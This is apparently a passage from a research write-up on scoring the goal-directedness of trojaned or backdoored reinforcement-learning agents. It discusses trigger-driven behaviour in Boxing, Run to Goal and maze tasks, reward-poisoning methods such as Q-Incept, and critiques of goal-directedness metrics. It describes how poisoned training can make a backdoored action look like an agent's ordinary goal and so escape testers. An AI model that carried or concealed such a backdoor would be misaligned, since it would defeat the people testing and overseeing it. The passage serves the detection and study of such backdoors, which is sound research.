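A negative score could mean that the agent wants to lose and is good at it, or that it wants to win and always chooses the worst move. Armstrong and Mindermann show that such pairs always exist, because reversing both the reward and the way the agent plans for it leaves the behavior unchanged. The two descriptions are also about equally simple, so simplicity doesn't favor either one. If attackers negated the game's reward while a Boxing agent was being trained, that history makes "wants to lose" the natural choice, but watching more matches wouldn't add support for it.

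This ambiguity matters little in practice because both readings predict the same punches. A larger risk is that a reflex can score below zero, as the CartPole agent's constant push should on the signed score for keeping the pole up. The comparison with the most damaging fixed action is therefore still needed when the score is negative.

Scoring several utilities can also show what kind of failure an agent pursues. The trojaned humanoid in Run to Goal tied far more games than a normal agent and lost fewer, so a utility that values ties as much as losses should fit its play better than one that values only losses.

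### Later refinements and criticisms

A score based on behavior can miss a goal that the agent lacks the skill to reach. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by comparing an agent's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities. An agent scores 0 if it performs no better than random, 1 if it fully uses its abilities, and below 0 if it does worse than random, which the paper calls "anti-goal-directedness".

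This could work well for trojaned policies because the untriggered task lets us estimate the agent's abilities. Suppose an agent reaches a moved green square in 60% of untriggered tests and a moved purple one in 50% of triggered tests, while random play reaches either in 10%. On this scale the triggered score is $(50-10)/(60-10) = 0.8$, so the trigger seems to direct most of the agent's skill toward purple. The estimate is fair only if the two squares are equally hard to reach.

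Mistakes can also show that an agent is drawn to something besides its main goal, a pattern that a fixed error rate would treat as noise. In the maze where Arghal and colleagues left a useless key, 75% of the language model's wrong moves went toward the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. To a tester who scored only the main goal, the agent would look competent and its errors random. It would be worth checking whether a triggered agent's errors also tend toward a particular object or place.

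In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard criticize the maximum-entropy measure. They describe a maze with no cheese, where a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering. They also describe a maze where every path ends in a black hole, so the mouse reaches it whatever it does. The measure gives a score of zero when the agent can't affect the outcome, but they point out that zero is then also the highest possible score. A tester could avoid misreading this zero by reporting each environment's maximum score next to the agent's.

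Their objection about how finely to define a goal is harder to answer, because a mouse that goes to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something yellow. They also argue that the calculation becomes intractable when several agents respond to one another, which is a problem for scoring backdoors in competitive games and StarCraft teams. A tester can freeze the other players' policies and treat them as part of the environment, but the score then applies only to those players.

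Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such scores measure how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. Similarly, *The Veto Variable* (2026) holds that a high score shows that behavior is close to maximizing some objective, but not that the objective is the agent's own. A good fit may be enough to distinguish a triggered reflex from target-seeking, provided it holds in layouts where the reflex would fail.

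Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new setting, because its choice also depends on what it expects its actions to cause. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments work in its usual patients and is then used on patients whose blood pressure another drug holds fixed. On a scale where the best outcome is 1, the earlier data are compatible with the AI expecting the second treatment to be anywhere from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better than the first. We therefore can't predict which treatment it will choose, even though we know what it is trying to maximize.

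The same gap affects tests of agents that have learned false consequences. An agent trained with Q-Incept takes the target action whatever the layout, so a tester who scored it using the true consequences would count the behavior as a reflex. If the tester instead calculated the utilities from the altered training records, the same actions might fit the agent's ordinary goal almost perfectly.
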